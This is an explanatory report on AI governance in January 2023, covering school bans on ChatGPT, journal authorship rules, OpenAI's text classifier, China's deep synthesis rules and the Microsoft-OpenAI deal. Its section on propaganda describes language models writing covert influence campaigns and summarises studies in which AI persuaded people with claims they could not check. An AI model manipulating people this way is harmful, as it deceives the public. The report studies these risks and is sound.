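# AI governance in January 2023: the first full calendar month after ChatGPT's release

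## The rules that existed and how schools and publishers responded to ChatGPT

AI governance consists of the laws, official guidance, company policies and institutional rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In January 2023 many schools, publishers and governments were still working out their first response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, had released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and answer questions. Anyone could use it free through a web page, and it could write a passable school essay in seconds. It also made things up. Government Technology's *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT* quoted OpenAI's warning, in its launch notes, of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

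Very little law directly addressed products like ChatGPT. On 1 January 2023, the main Western texts on AI were either voluntary guidance, which organisations could choose whether to follow, or unfinished drafts. The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. It would sort AI systems by risk, ban a few uses and put duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. National governments had agreed their version in December 2022, but the European Parliament had not, so the Act did not yet bind any company. (It entered into force in August 2024.) In the United States, the White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a set of five principles with no legal force. The British government had proposed in July 2022 that existing regulators apply a few shared principles to AI in their own fields, at first without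 a new statute.

China was ahead of other countries, with binding rules on synthetic media that took effect on 10 January. Elsewhere, older laws on privacy, copyright and discrimination applied to AI companies, though legislators had not written them with chatbots in mind. British and American lawmakers heard their first warnings only in the last week of the month. Organisations that could change their own rules within days therefore made the earliest decisions about ChatGPT.

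### New York City's school block

The most prominent of these was the New York City school system, the largest in the United States. News that it had blocked ChatGPT broke in the first week of January, although Jenna Lyle, a spokeswoman, told Government Technology that the education department had acted in December at schools' request. She cited "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's content. She added that a tool that gives quick answers does not build critical thinking or problem-solving skills.

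The district used a web filter to block ChatGPT, adding it to a list of restricted sites that, according to Education Week (2023), also included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube. The filter covered 1,851 schools with more than a million students, according to The Batch's *ChatGPT Backlash*, but only on the district's own networks and devices. Schools that wanted to teach about AI could request access.

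Other large districts were split, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. Los Angeles had blocked the site in December as a precaution, "while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted". Baltimore County had blocked it on student devices without adopting a new policy. Chicago and Prince George's County, Maryland, left it open while they reviewed it, and Philadelphia had not blocked it either. A spokesperson for Cobb County, Georgia, thought it could be a valuable tool in the hands of a good teacher.

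*New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2023) collects objections from several education specialists who thought New York had made a mistake. Joseph South of the International Society for Technology in Education said a student could open the site at home, copy the text and submit it through the district's own system. Mary Beth Hertz, a Philadelphia teacher, said a school filter cuts off only students who have no computer or internet connection at home. Andreas Oranje of the Educational Testing Service, a large maker of exams, wanted teachers to redesign assignments so that they still exercised the intended skills even with ChatGPT available.

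If the block is meant to stop cheating on homework, there is no good answer to South's objection. The block makes more sense as a rule about what happens during lessons, which is closer to the reasons Lyle gave.

The city dropped the ban within months. In a piece published on 18 May 2023, the schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had "overlooked the potential of generative AI", meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video. He now encouraged schools to explore it. Government Technology reported in 2026 that use by students and teachers had grown since the ban ended, while citywide rules had not kept up. In guidance that March, the city promised a "traffic-light" system sorting uses into permitted, needing approval and forbidden.

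In September 2026, the city restricted AI again, going much further than in 2023. New York City Public Schools put a moratorium on student-facing generative AI through eighth grade for the 2026-27 school year. It covers about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the system's students (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). High schools may make limited use of AI, such as for AI literacy and career preparation, and assistive technology for students with disabilities is still allowed. Teachers may still plan lessons and translate materials with approved tools, but Taitt reported in *No AI until high school* that they may not use AI to grade work, counsel students in crisis or write special education plans. Parent groups had campaigned for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council had signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms. Los Angeles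 was also restricting student use (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*).

The district's reasoning has changed less than its policy. In its 2026 text, the district worries that generative AI lets students "bypass thinking they need to do themselves", which is more or less what Lyle said in January 2023. The first block named one website, while the moratorium covers a whole class of software, including AI tutors and features inside products that schools had already bought. This breadth makes the moratorium harder to apply, and Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) found that, days before classes began, the city had still not said which tools were affected.

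### What conferences and journals allowed

Researchers faced a similar problem, and specialists in the technology acted first. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, banned text generated by a large language model from papers for its 2023 meeting, unless the text was part of an experiment the paper analyzed. Authors protested, and VentureBeat quoted a doctoral student at the University of Toronto who saw no reason for a blanket ban on a tool that non-native English speakers used for legitimate help.

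The programme chairs responded in ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM*. They wrote that the ban applied to text produced entirely by a model, and that authors could still use a model to edit or polish their own sentences. They noted that nobody had settled whether generated text counts as new work or as a derivative of the training material, or who owns it, and that ChatGPT had been public for less than two months. Because the answers would affect people's careers, the chairs preferred to be conservative for a year and then review the policy.

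ICML's organisers also admitted that generated text is hard to detect. They planned no automated screening and would investigate a paper only if someone raised a serious concern, through the process already used for plagiarism. The rule therefore relied on authors' honesty. Its central distinction between editing and generating was also unclear, because someone who drafts rough notes and asks a model for clean paragraphs has done something in between. By 2026 the conference was dealing with the use of models in peer review, where a single rule proved unworkable. About 40% of those who answered ICML's survey said they would be hampered, and might stop reviewing, without a model's help in writing. The organisers ended up running two policies side by side.

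The pressing question for journals was whether ChatGPT could be an author, because several research papers had already listed it as one, Chemistry World reported. *Nature* set out two principles in an editorial, *Tools such as ChatGPT threaten transparent science* (2023), and all Springer Nature journals adopted them. NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) reproduced both. The first is that a language model cannot be an author, because authors must take responsibility for their work, including any errors or fraud, and a program cannot. The second is that researchers may use a model but should say so in the methods or acknowledgements. This follows from an older norm that readers can judge a result only if they know how the researchers got it.

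The *Science* journals also refused to accept an AI program as an author, but went further by barring text, figures and images made with such tools. Authors already signed a statement that their work was original, and Holden Thorp, the journals' editor-in-chief, argued that text from ChatGPT was plagiarised from ChatGPT. Breaking these rules would count as scientific misconduct, on a par with doctoring images.

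*Nature*'s accountability argument has held up better than Thorp's plagiarism argument. It applies however good the models become, whereas Thorp's works only if a program can be a victim of plagiarism, which is not obvious. *Science* relaxed its rule in November 2023 and began to accept AI-assisted writing that authors disclose. In January 2023, though, both journals' policies had the same weakness as ICML's, because an editor who suspected undeclared use had no reliable way to check.

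### OpenAI's detector

As a partial remedy, OpenAI released a free tool on 31 January that estimated whether a person or a machine had written a passage. Edward Tian, a Princeton student, had already built GPTZero, which measured how predictable a text's words and sentences were, on the theory that people write less evenly than models do. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) described a different method. The company further trained a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a human and one by an AI system, to label new passages. It then set the threshold so that the tool would call a text "likely AI-written" only when its confidence was very high.

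Even so, the results were poor. On a set of difficult English texts, the tool caught 26% of the machine-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. If a teacher had 100 essays, 20 of them machine-written, the tool would flag about 5 of those 20 and about 7 of the 80 honest ones. More than half of the 12 students under suspicion would have done nothing wrong. At these error rates, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if over a quarter of the essays are machine-written. The rates for real classroom essays might have been somewhat different, but OpenAI itself said that nobody should use the tool as the main basis for a decision. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, repeated the warning to the press on launch day, according to Fortune (2023).

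The high threshold explains part of the classifier's failure. Raising the threshold protects honest writers but lets more machine text through, and no setting helps much when the classifier cannot reliably tell the two kinds of writing apart. The tool was also very unreliable below 1,000 characters, did worse in languages other than English, and could be confidently wrong about writing unlike its training examples. Students could also evade it by editing the text. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

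Detectors have improved a good deal since then. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, while the open-source detector did much worse. The claim that detection is impossible is therefore outdated, although detectors still vary widely in quality. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a school system that checked one honest essay from each of a million students would wrongly accuse 10,000 of them.

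### Propaganda and the evidence on persuasion

OpenAI had listed automated misinformation campaigns, alongside cheating, among the problems a classifier might help with. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, was the fullest early study of the misinformation danger. Researchers from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI wrote it, drawing on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The paper defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to sway a target audience's opinions.

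They argue that language models make propaganda cheaper. A propagandist has to pay people to invent fake personas and write what those personas say. A language model does much of that work for very little money, so more groups can afford a campaign, and firms that sell propaganda as a service can offer more of it. Earlier experiments gave some evidence for this. In 2019 a medical student at Harvard used GPT-2, an early and much weaker OpenAI model, to write comments on a healthcare proposal and sent them to the state of Idaho. Volunteers later could not tell them from comments written by people. Researchers also sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators answered both at the same rate, and on others they answered the GPT-3 emails only slightly less often.

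Language models also change the content of propaganda. Investigators often exposed fake accounts because they posted identical text, and a model can word every post differently. It can also write fluently for an audience whose slang and culture the propagandist does not know. Goldstein and colleagues describe a news site run by Russian military intelligence that was exposed when its invented journalists plagiarised one another. With a language model, its operators would not have needed to copy text. The researchers also foresaw a new kind of propaganda in which chatbots argue with their targets one at a time, but they cautioned that the payoff would depend on how persuasive such text turned out to be.

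Their proposals follow the steps a propagandist has to complete:

- **Building a model.** Developers could plant traces in training data that make a model's output detectable, and governments could control access to AI hardware.
- **Getting access to it.** AI companies could restrict how customers use their models and agree on norms for releasing them.
- **Spreading the text.** Social media platforms could work with AI companies to identify generated posts, or require proof that an account belongs to a person.
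- **Changing beliefs.** Schools and other institutions could teach media literacy, and developers could give readers tools for judging what they see.

The paper endorsed none of these measures outright and said no single one would be enough. Limits on access, for instance, do little against a marketing firm with a legitimate account that sells propaganda on the side, and some capable models were already free to download.

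In 2023 people could only guess how persuasive AI-generated text would be, but by 2026 researchers had measured it and found it very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

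The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly, while debaters needed a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. This is probably the study's most troubling finding for anyone worried about propaganda. Among participants the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

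All of these people had agreed to take part, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. People exposed to covert propaganda haven't agreed to a conversation or set aside time for one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the scenario of 2023. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions: a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of the covert version moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

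Both studies find that a sustained argument with an AI changes minds, so they agree more than their titles suggest. Velez and colleagues add that such arguments seldom happen unless someone arranges them. Their covert chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, so some participants may have seen few of its arguments, and the experiment covered a single policy. It is better evidence about how much people are exposed to hidden arguments than about how well those arguments persuade people who read them.

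Observers of real campaigns report a similar gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory results have not appeared outside the laboratory, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments imply. A successful covert campaign would be hard to detect, so the lack of visible cases is only weak evidence of this gap. If the main obstacle is reaching people, the most useful of the 2023 proposals are probably those aimed at how text spreads.

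Neither experiment is relevant to the simpler trick in the 2023 paper, in which a small group posts thousands of differently worded comments to pass as a crowd. The trick doesn't require long conversations, and the Idaho test suggests that models from 2019 were already good enough for it.

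## 10 January: China's rules on synthetic media take effect

China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023. They made two of the defences that Goldstein and colleagues discussed legally required, marking machine-made content and checking that a real person stands behind an account. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Companies had to comply with the Provisions, whereas the risk framework that the United States published later that month was voluntary.

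### From face swaps to chatbots

The rules grew out of worries about faked video. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, traces the rules back to February 2019, when a clip from a 1994 television drama went viral after an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face on another's body. Within two days the user had removed the clip and apologised. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese store. The CAC responded in November with hurried rules on online audio and video, whose scope was unclear. In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for regulation of deepfakes.

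The technology company Tencent's research institute had already argued in a May 2020 report that "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral term for all AI-generated media. Regulators adopted the term and defined it just as broadly. Sheehan thinks the report may have partly backfired, because it drew attention to kinds of generated content, including text, that nobody would have called a deepfake.

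The CAC published a draft on 28 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out. Its definition of deep synthesis already included text generation and "question-and-answer dialogues", as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). The public had until 28 February to comment, according to China Briefing's *China to Regulate Deep Synthesis (Deepfake) Technology Starting 2023*. The CAC adopted the final version on 3 November. The official Chinese text is dated 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's release, and was published on 11 December. A chatbot like ChatGPT therefore fell under the rules from the first day, although the drafters had not foreseen how capable or popular one would be.

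Between the draft and the final text, the CAC dropped fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a duty to stop spreading content that lacked a required label. It added harm to "the image of the nation" to the list of forbidden uses. It also told companies to report illegal content to the authorities, where the draft had asked for reports only about false information.

### What the rules required

A company's duties depend on its role, and most fall on service providers, who offer deep synthesis online. Article 23 distinguishes them from technical supporters, who supply the technology behind a service, and users, who make or spread content with it.

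Under Article 9, a provider must verify its users' real identities, for instance through a mobile phone number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish. Article 10 requires it to use software or human reviewers to check what users enter and what the system produces. It must also keep a database of features that identify illegal or undesirable content. When it finds such content, it must keep a record, inform the authorities and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account.

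Article 14 gives faces and voices some extra protection. If a tool can edit them, the company must prompt users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. The company does not have to check that users have done so, which means a fraudster can ignore the prompt. The article also requires providers and technical supporters to keep their training data secure, and to follow privacy rules if the data include personal information.

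Article 15 requires a security assessment of any tool that generates or edits faces, voices, or objects and scenes that might affect national security or the nation's image. The company may carry out the assessment itself or hire a specialist. Article 20 requires an assessment of new products with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization", an official phrase for services through which people can air opinions or organise. Article 19 also requires providers of such services to file their algorithms in a government registry, which China set up for recommendation algorithms in 2022. Sheehan found from the CAC's user manual that companies had to list their training datasets and upload a self-assessment, most of which the public never sees.

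The rules on marking content combine a hidden mark with a visible label. Article 16 requires a technical mark that does not interfere with use on everything a service generates or edits, so that someone can later trace it. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label, but only where the content might confuse or mislead the public. It applies to:

- chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person;
- synthetic or imitated voices;
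- generated, swapped or manipulated faces, and manipulated body movements;
- realistic immersive scenes;
- any other service that generates content or changes it significantly.

For lighter editing, the provider only has to offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone from using technical means to remove, alter or hide either kind of marking.

### A chatbot launched that month

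Suppose a Chinese company launched a ChatGPT-like app in January 2023, using another firm's language model. The Provisions contain no full timetable, but the company's duties would have applied roughly in this order.

| Stage | Chatbot company | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Set up internal controls and user rules (Articles 7 and 8); assess security (Article 20) | Secure the training data and protect personal information in it (Article 14) |
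| At sign-up | Verify the user's identity (Article 9) | No duty |
| During a conversation | Review questions and answers (Article 10); add a hidden mark and keep logs (Article 16); add a visible label if the text could mislead (Article 17) | No duty |
| Within ten working days of launch | File the algorithm (Article 19) | File the algorithm (Article 19) |
| While the service runs | Rebut false information (Article 11); handle complaints (Article 12); review the algorithm regularly (Article 15) | Review the algorithm regularly (Article 15) |

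The ten-day limit comes from the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. If the model could produce faces or voices, both firms would also have needed the Article 15 assessment.

It was less clear whether a chatbot had "public opinion properties". Rahmat Lim's *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology* (2023), a law firm's guide from the week before the rules took effect, lists the services that count, including forums, chat rooms, short videos, "small programs" and anything else that gives the public a channel for its opinions. A private conversation with a machine does not obviously belong on that list, but a cautious company would have filed anyway, especially if it ran its chatbot as a small program inside another app.

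The labelling duty was also awkward to apply to text. People who read a chatbot's answer on a forum may not know that a machine wrote it, even though the original user did. Plain text copied from a chat window has no attached file that could carry a hidden mark, and the Provisions offered no method for dealing with this.

A firm in Hangzhou launched the chatbot ChatYuan on 3 February 2023 and suspended it on 9 February, telling users that it had violated existing regulations, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023). The firm later changed its explanation to "system maintenance". Many users blamed a viral screenshot in which the chatbot called China's economic outlook "not optimistic", though the firm had not confirmed this. ChatYuan already had a filter, and when a user asked for its view of Xi Jinping, it replied that the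 question contained forbidden terms.

### WeChat removes the ChatGPT programs

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so developers there built unofficial ways to use it. Many used mini programs, small apps that run inside Tencent's WeChat, the country's largest social network. Pandaily's *Tencent’s WeChat Restricts ChatGPT Mini Programs* (2022) reported that these had disappeared by 16 December 2022. One displayed a notice that its content "did not fall within the scope of the platform's open service", according to Deng's *WeChat kicks out ChatGPT apps after third-party services flourished on Tencent platform*. Tencent gave no further explanation.

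The CAC had published the Provisions five days earlier, but they were not yet in force, and neither Deng nor Pandaily connects them to Tencent's removal of the programs. The programs were also unauthorised, which would have been reason enough to remove them.

More services closed in February 2023. Feng's *ChatGPT ban* describes one that WeChat users could no longer open. A notice attributed this to a violation of unspecified "relevant laws and regulations". Later that month, Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, the financial affiliate of Alibaba, not to offer ChatGPT. According to The Business Post's *Don’t offer ChatGPT services* (2023), which relayed the story, ChatGPT's uncensored answers had alarmed officials, and companies would have to report to them before launching their own chatbots. Mezha.Media's account mentioned the deep synthesis rules, but as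 another example of Beijing reacting quickly to new technology. The evidence of official pressure in February is fairly good, though it relies on anonymous sources. None of these reports gives the Provisions as the legal basis for that pressure or for the removals in December.

### Fraud prevention and control of speech

Officials presented the rules mainly as protection for the public. In a note published with the draft, the CAC wrote that lawbreakers were using deep synthesis to defame people and impersonate them for fraud. The day before the rules took effect, Global Times' *China’s first-ever deepfake rules go into effect* (2023) quoted an analyst who compared the new labels to the small notices on Chinese advertisements. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, but the public anger over Zao had already shown that the concern was genuine.

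The Provisions created no prison terms and only refer to existing criminal law, so Tech Monitor overstated the change when it suggested that sophisticated images of Winnie-the-Pooh, a long-standing way to mock Xi, could now lead to prison. Its broader worry, that the rules began "a new war on any online content" Beijing considered a threat to its legitimacy, has a firm basis in the text. Article 4 requires providers to keep to "the correct political direction", and Article 6 forbids providers and users to make or spread false news. Article 23, which defines terms such as "immersive scene", does not define false news. Anyone who reposts AI-generated news may use only items from officially recognised news sources.

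These clauses are more powerful when combined with the duties to check users' identities and review content. A person who writes something that officials regard as false has already given the company a phone number or identity card, and the company must report what it finds. Article 12 lets that person appeal to the company, but the company can hardly overrule the government about what is true.

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, argues that the overriding aim of China's AI rules is to control information, though he believes the scholars and officials who worked on them were sincerely concerned about social harms. He adds that the rules protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state. This seems the fairest description, since someone whose face appears in a fake video benefits from the labels and the complaints procedure, but the same rules also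 make it easier to find and silence a critic.

### From registration to approval

The Provisions had few penalties of their own. Article 22 refers to other laws, and on 9 January Global Times quoted the same analyst as saying that specific punishments had not yet been released. However, regulators could order a company with serious security risks to stop registering users or suspend parts of its service (Article 21). There is little public evidence of how often they did so in the first months.

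The registry turned out to matter more. Sheehan reports that ChatGPT quickly led the CAC to conclude that the new rules were insufficient. They covered only services provided over the internet, and labels designed for fake video did little about a chatbot's false or politically unwelcome answers. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring training data and generated content to be "true and accurate", a standard that no language model could meet. After companies and scholars debated the proposal, the CAC issued much less restrictive interim measures on generative AI in July, which took effect in August.

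The interim measures did not formally change the filing procedure, but in practice regulators began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made filing work much like licensing. The imaginary company would have filed its paperwork after launch in January 2023, but a year later it would have had to persuade the regulator before launch. A draft standard from October 2023 set out tests for this purpose. On sensitive subjects such as politics and ideology, more than 90% of a model's answers would have to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many such questions a model could refuse, so a company could no longer pass by having its chatbot decline to discuss politics.

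### Labels in practice

The requirements for the hidden mark and visible label became much more specific on 1 September 2025, when the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect alongside a mandatory technical standard. For the services listed in Article 17 of the Provisions, the measures specify where a label goes, such as the opening screen of a video or the beginning, middle or end of a text. The hidden mark from Article 16 must now be in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the file) and identify the provider and the item. Watermarks in the content itself are encouraged but optional. Users can still request output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep logs for at least six months.

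Platforms that host content must also check whether it is AI-generated. If a file's metadata identify it as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers so. If the metadata do not but the uploader declares it AI-generated, the platform must warn that it may be. If the platform itself finds traces of generation, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. This last check is meant to catch people who evade the others, since a screenshot or re-recorded video does not keep the original metadata, but it works only as well as the platform's detection software.

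Labelling appears to be widespread but easy to escape. The CAC said in September 2026 that major chatbots, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, had improved their compliance, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). A separate drive against false content without AI labels had led to action against 13,421 accounts, the Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社, 2026) reported. In the first phase of a wider campaign that began in April 2026, regulators also acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. A second phase led to the removal of 5.61 million items and action against 49,000 accounts. These are the regulator's own totals, and they cover fraud, pornography and impersonation as well as missing labels. They indicate that enforcement has become extensive, but they don't measure what share of AI-generated content carries a label.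 An independent audit in which researchers uploaded unlabelled files and counted how many the platforms caught would be far more informative.

Regulators have kept adding rules for particular products. Since 1 September 2026, AI-generated micro-dramas, which are series of very short episodes, have had to carry a notice in every episode, and a new national standard makes businesses answerable for what their customer-service chatbots promise, the Hong Kong China News Agency reported. In November 2026 police also publicised ten cases of AI-made rumours, including a fake video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing as visitors fled. Its maker, who wanted followers, faced criminal proceedings, according to Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). The police objected to the panic the video had caused, and causing panic would have been an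 offence even without a labelling rule.

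## 23 to 26 January: Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the first warnings to lawmakers

OpenAI was losing money in January 2023 and needed a lot of computing power. On Monday 23 January it announced that Microsoft, already its largest backer, would provide more money and more computers. Two days later an Oxford researcher told British MPs that a future AI system could kill everyone. By the end of the week two American congressmen had used ChatGPT to write a resolution and a speech about AI.

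### What the companies announced and what the press reported

The two companies published short statements with few details. Microsoft described a "third phase" of the partnership, after investments in 2019 and 2021. It called the new investment "multiyear, multibillion dollar" but did not disclose the amount (DW, *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI*, 2023). Microsoft said it would build more supercomputers for OpenAI's research and put OpenAI's models into its own products. OpenAI would run its research and products only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI (2023) added that it "remains a capped-profit company" and that its non-profit still governed it.

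The $10 billion figure came from journalists. *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) reported it as an upper limit two weeks before the announcement. The day after the announcement, *Who’s getting the better deal in Microsoft’s $10 billion tie-up* (Kahn, 2023) described terms from unnamed sources and documents Fortune had seen. The deal valued OpenAI at close to $29 billion, and Microsoft had already invested $3 billion, including $2 billion invested quietly in 2021. Kahn could not establish how much of the $10 billion was cash or over how many years Microsoft would pay it. Much of it may have been computing time on Azure.

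### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any return above that belonged to the non-profit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now".

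Under the reported terms, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it had made a further $92 billion, after which its shares would pass to the non-profit. The table applies these terms to a hypothetical OpenAI with a steady profit of $10 billion a year.

| Stage (as reported) | Microsoft's yearly income | Total paid to Microsoft | Profit OpenAI needs to make | Time |
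|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the investment, at 75% | $7.5 billion | $13 billion | about $17 billion | under 2 years |
| Earning the capped return, at 49% | $4.9 billion | $92 billion | about $188 billion | about 19 years |
| After the cap | nothing | nothing more | no target | no limit |

OpenAI would therefore have to make about $205 billion in profit before Microsoft's claim ended. A return of $92 billion on $13 billion is about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's remark about single digits.

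Accounts of the deal differed somewhat. Mathews and Kahn cited the news site Semafor, which reported that in the second stage other investors would receive another 49% and the non-profit 2%, or $200 million of each $10 billion. Fortune (2023) also found that some "first close partners" would get their money back before Microsoft got anything.

OpenAI had revenue of about $35 million in 2022 and projected a loss of more than $508 million. Kahn tried a scenario he considered hugely optimistic, in which the company made $350 million in 2024 and doubled its profit every year. Even then, Microsoft would take about a decade to reach its cap.

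### Whether the non-profit could restrain the company

A non-profit board formally controlled OpenAI, but the company trained all its models on Microsoft's computers and relied on Microsoft for most of its money. It was doubtful whether the board could refuse Microsoft anything important.

OpenAI answered that the structure let it raise capital "without sacrificing our core beliefs" about safety and sharing the benefits of AI. The 2019 rules partly supported this claim. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, although one OpenAI director, the investor Reid Hoffman, also sat on Microsoft's board.

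These rules limited what investors could vote on but did much less to limit Microsoft's bargaining power. If the board fell out with Microsoft, it would keep its legal authority but might have nowhere to train OpenAI's next model. Anonymous former employees told Kahn that even the 2019 investment had pushed OpenAI towards commercial products and towards language models at the expense of other research. OpenAI's own statements are consistent with their account. In 2019 it said it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and by January 2023 it was selling access to its models and expected revenue of $1 billion in 2024.

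The non-profit board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it fired Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors behind the decision, lost their seats, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Dependence on Microsoft only partly explains why the board could not make the dismissal last. Microsoft's offer gave the staff somewhere to go, but many of them also owned shares that would have lost value if OpenAI collapsed.

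Competition authorities also examined the partnership. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships of this kind could make it costly for an AI developer to change cloud provider. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it had no merger to investigate. It found that Microsoft had had "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it.

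OpenAI then gave up the capped-profit structure. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* explains that OpenAI first held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, either of whom could have blocked its plans, and then promised that the non-profit would stay in control. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission and no limit on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees it and owns 26%. Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion according to Fortune (2025). On paper, that stake was worth more than the $105 billion that Microsoft could have collected in total under the terms reported in 2023, and it does not eventually pass to the non-profit.

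OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft's computers. OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April 2026 that makes Microsoft its "primary" cloud partner. Windows Central reported that OpenAI can now serve customers through any cloud and that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, but with an upper limit. *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*, by Muppidi and Holmes, puts that share at 20%. OpenAI has also given up the cap on investors' profits that was supposed to protect its mission.

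Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued it over its change from charity to business and also named Microsoft as a defendant. The case made public more than 200 documents, including emails and depositions, that showed how Microsoft had "pursued, rebuffed and backed" OpenAI over a decade, in GeekWire's words. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they also did not rule on whether Microsoft had helped it do so. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

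### Michael Cohen's argument to the House of Commons

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first hearing of its inquiry into AI governance on Wednesday 25 January. Greg Clark, its chair, had asked ChatGPT to suggest three questions and found that they closely resembled the committee's own. The clerks thought ChatGPT had probably drawn on the inquiry's terms of reference, but this was unlikely because the inquiry had begun in October 2022 and ChatGPT still had little information about events after 2021.

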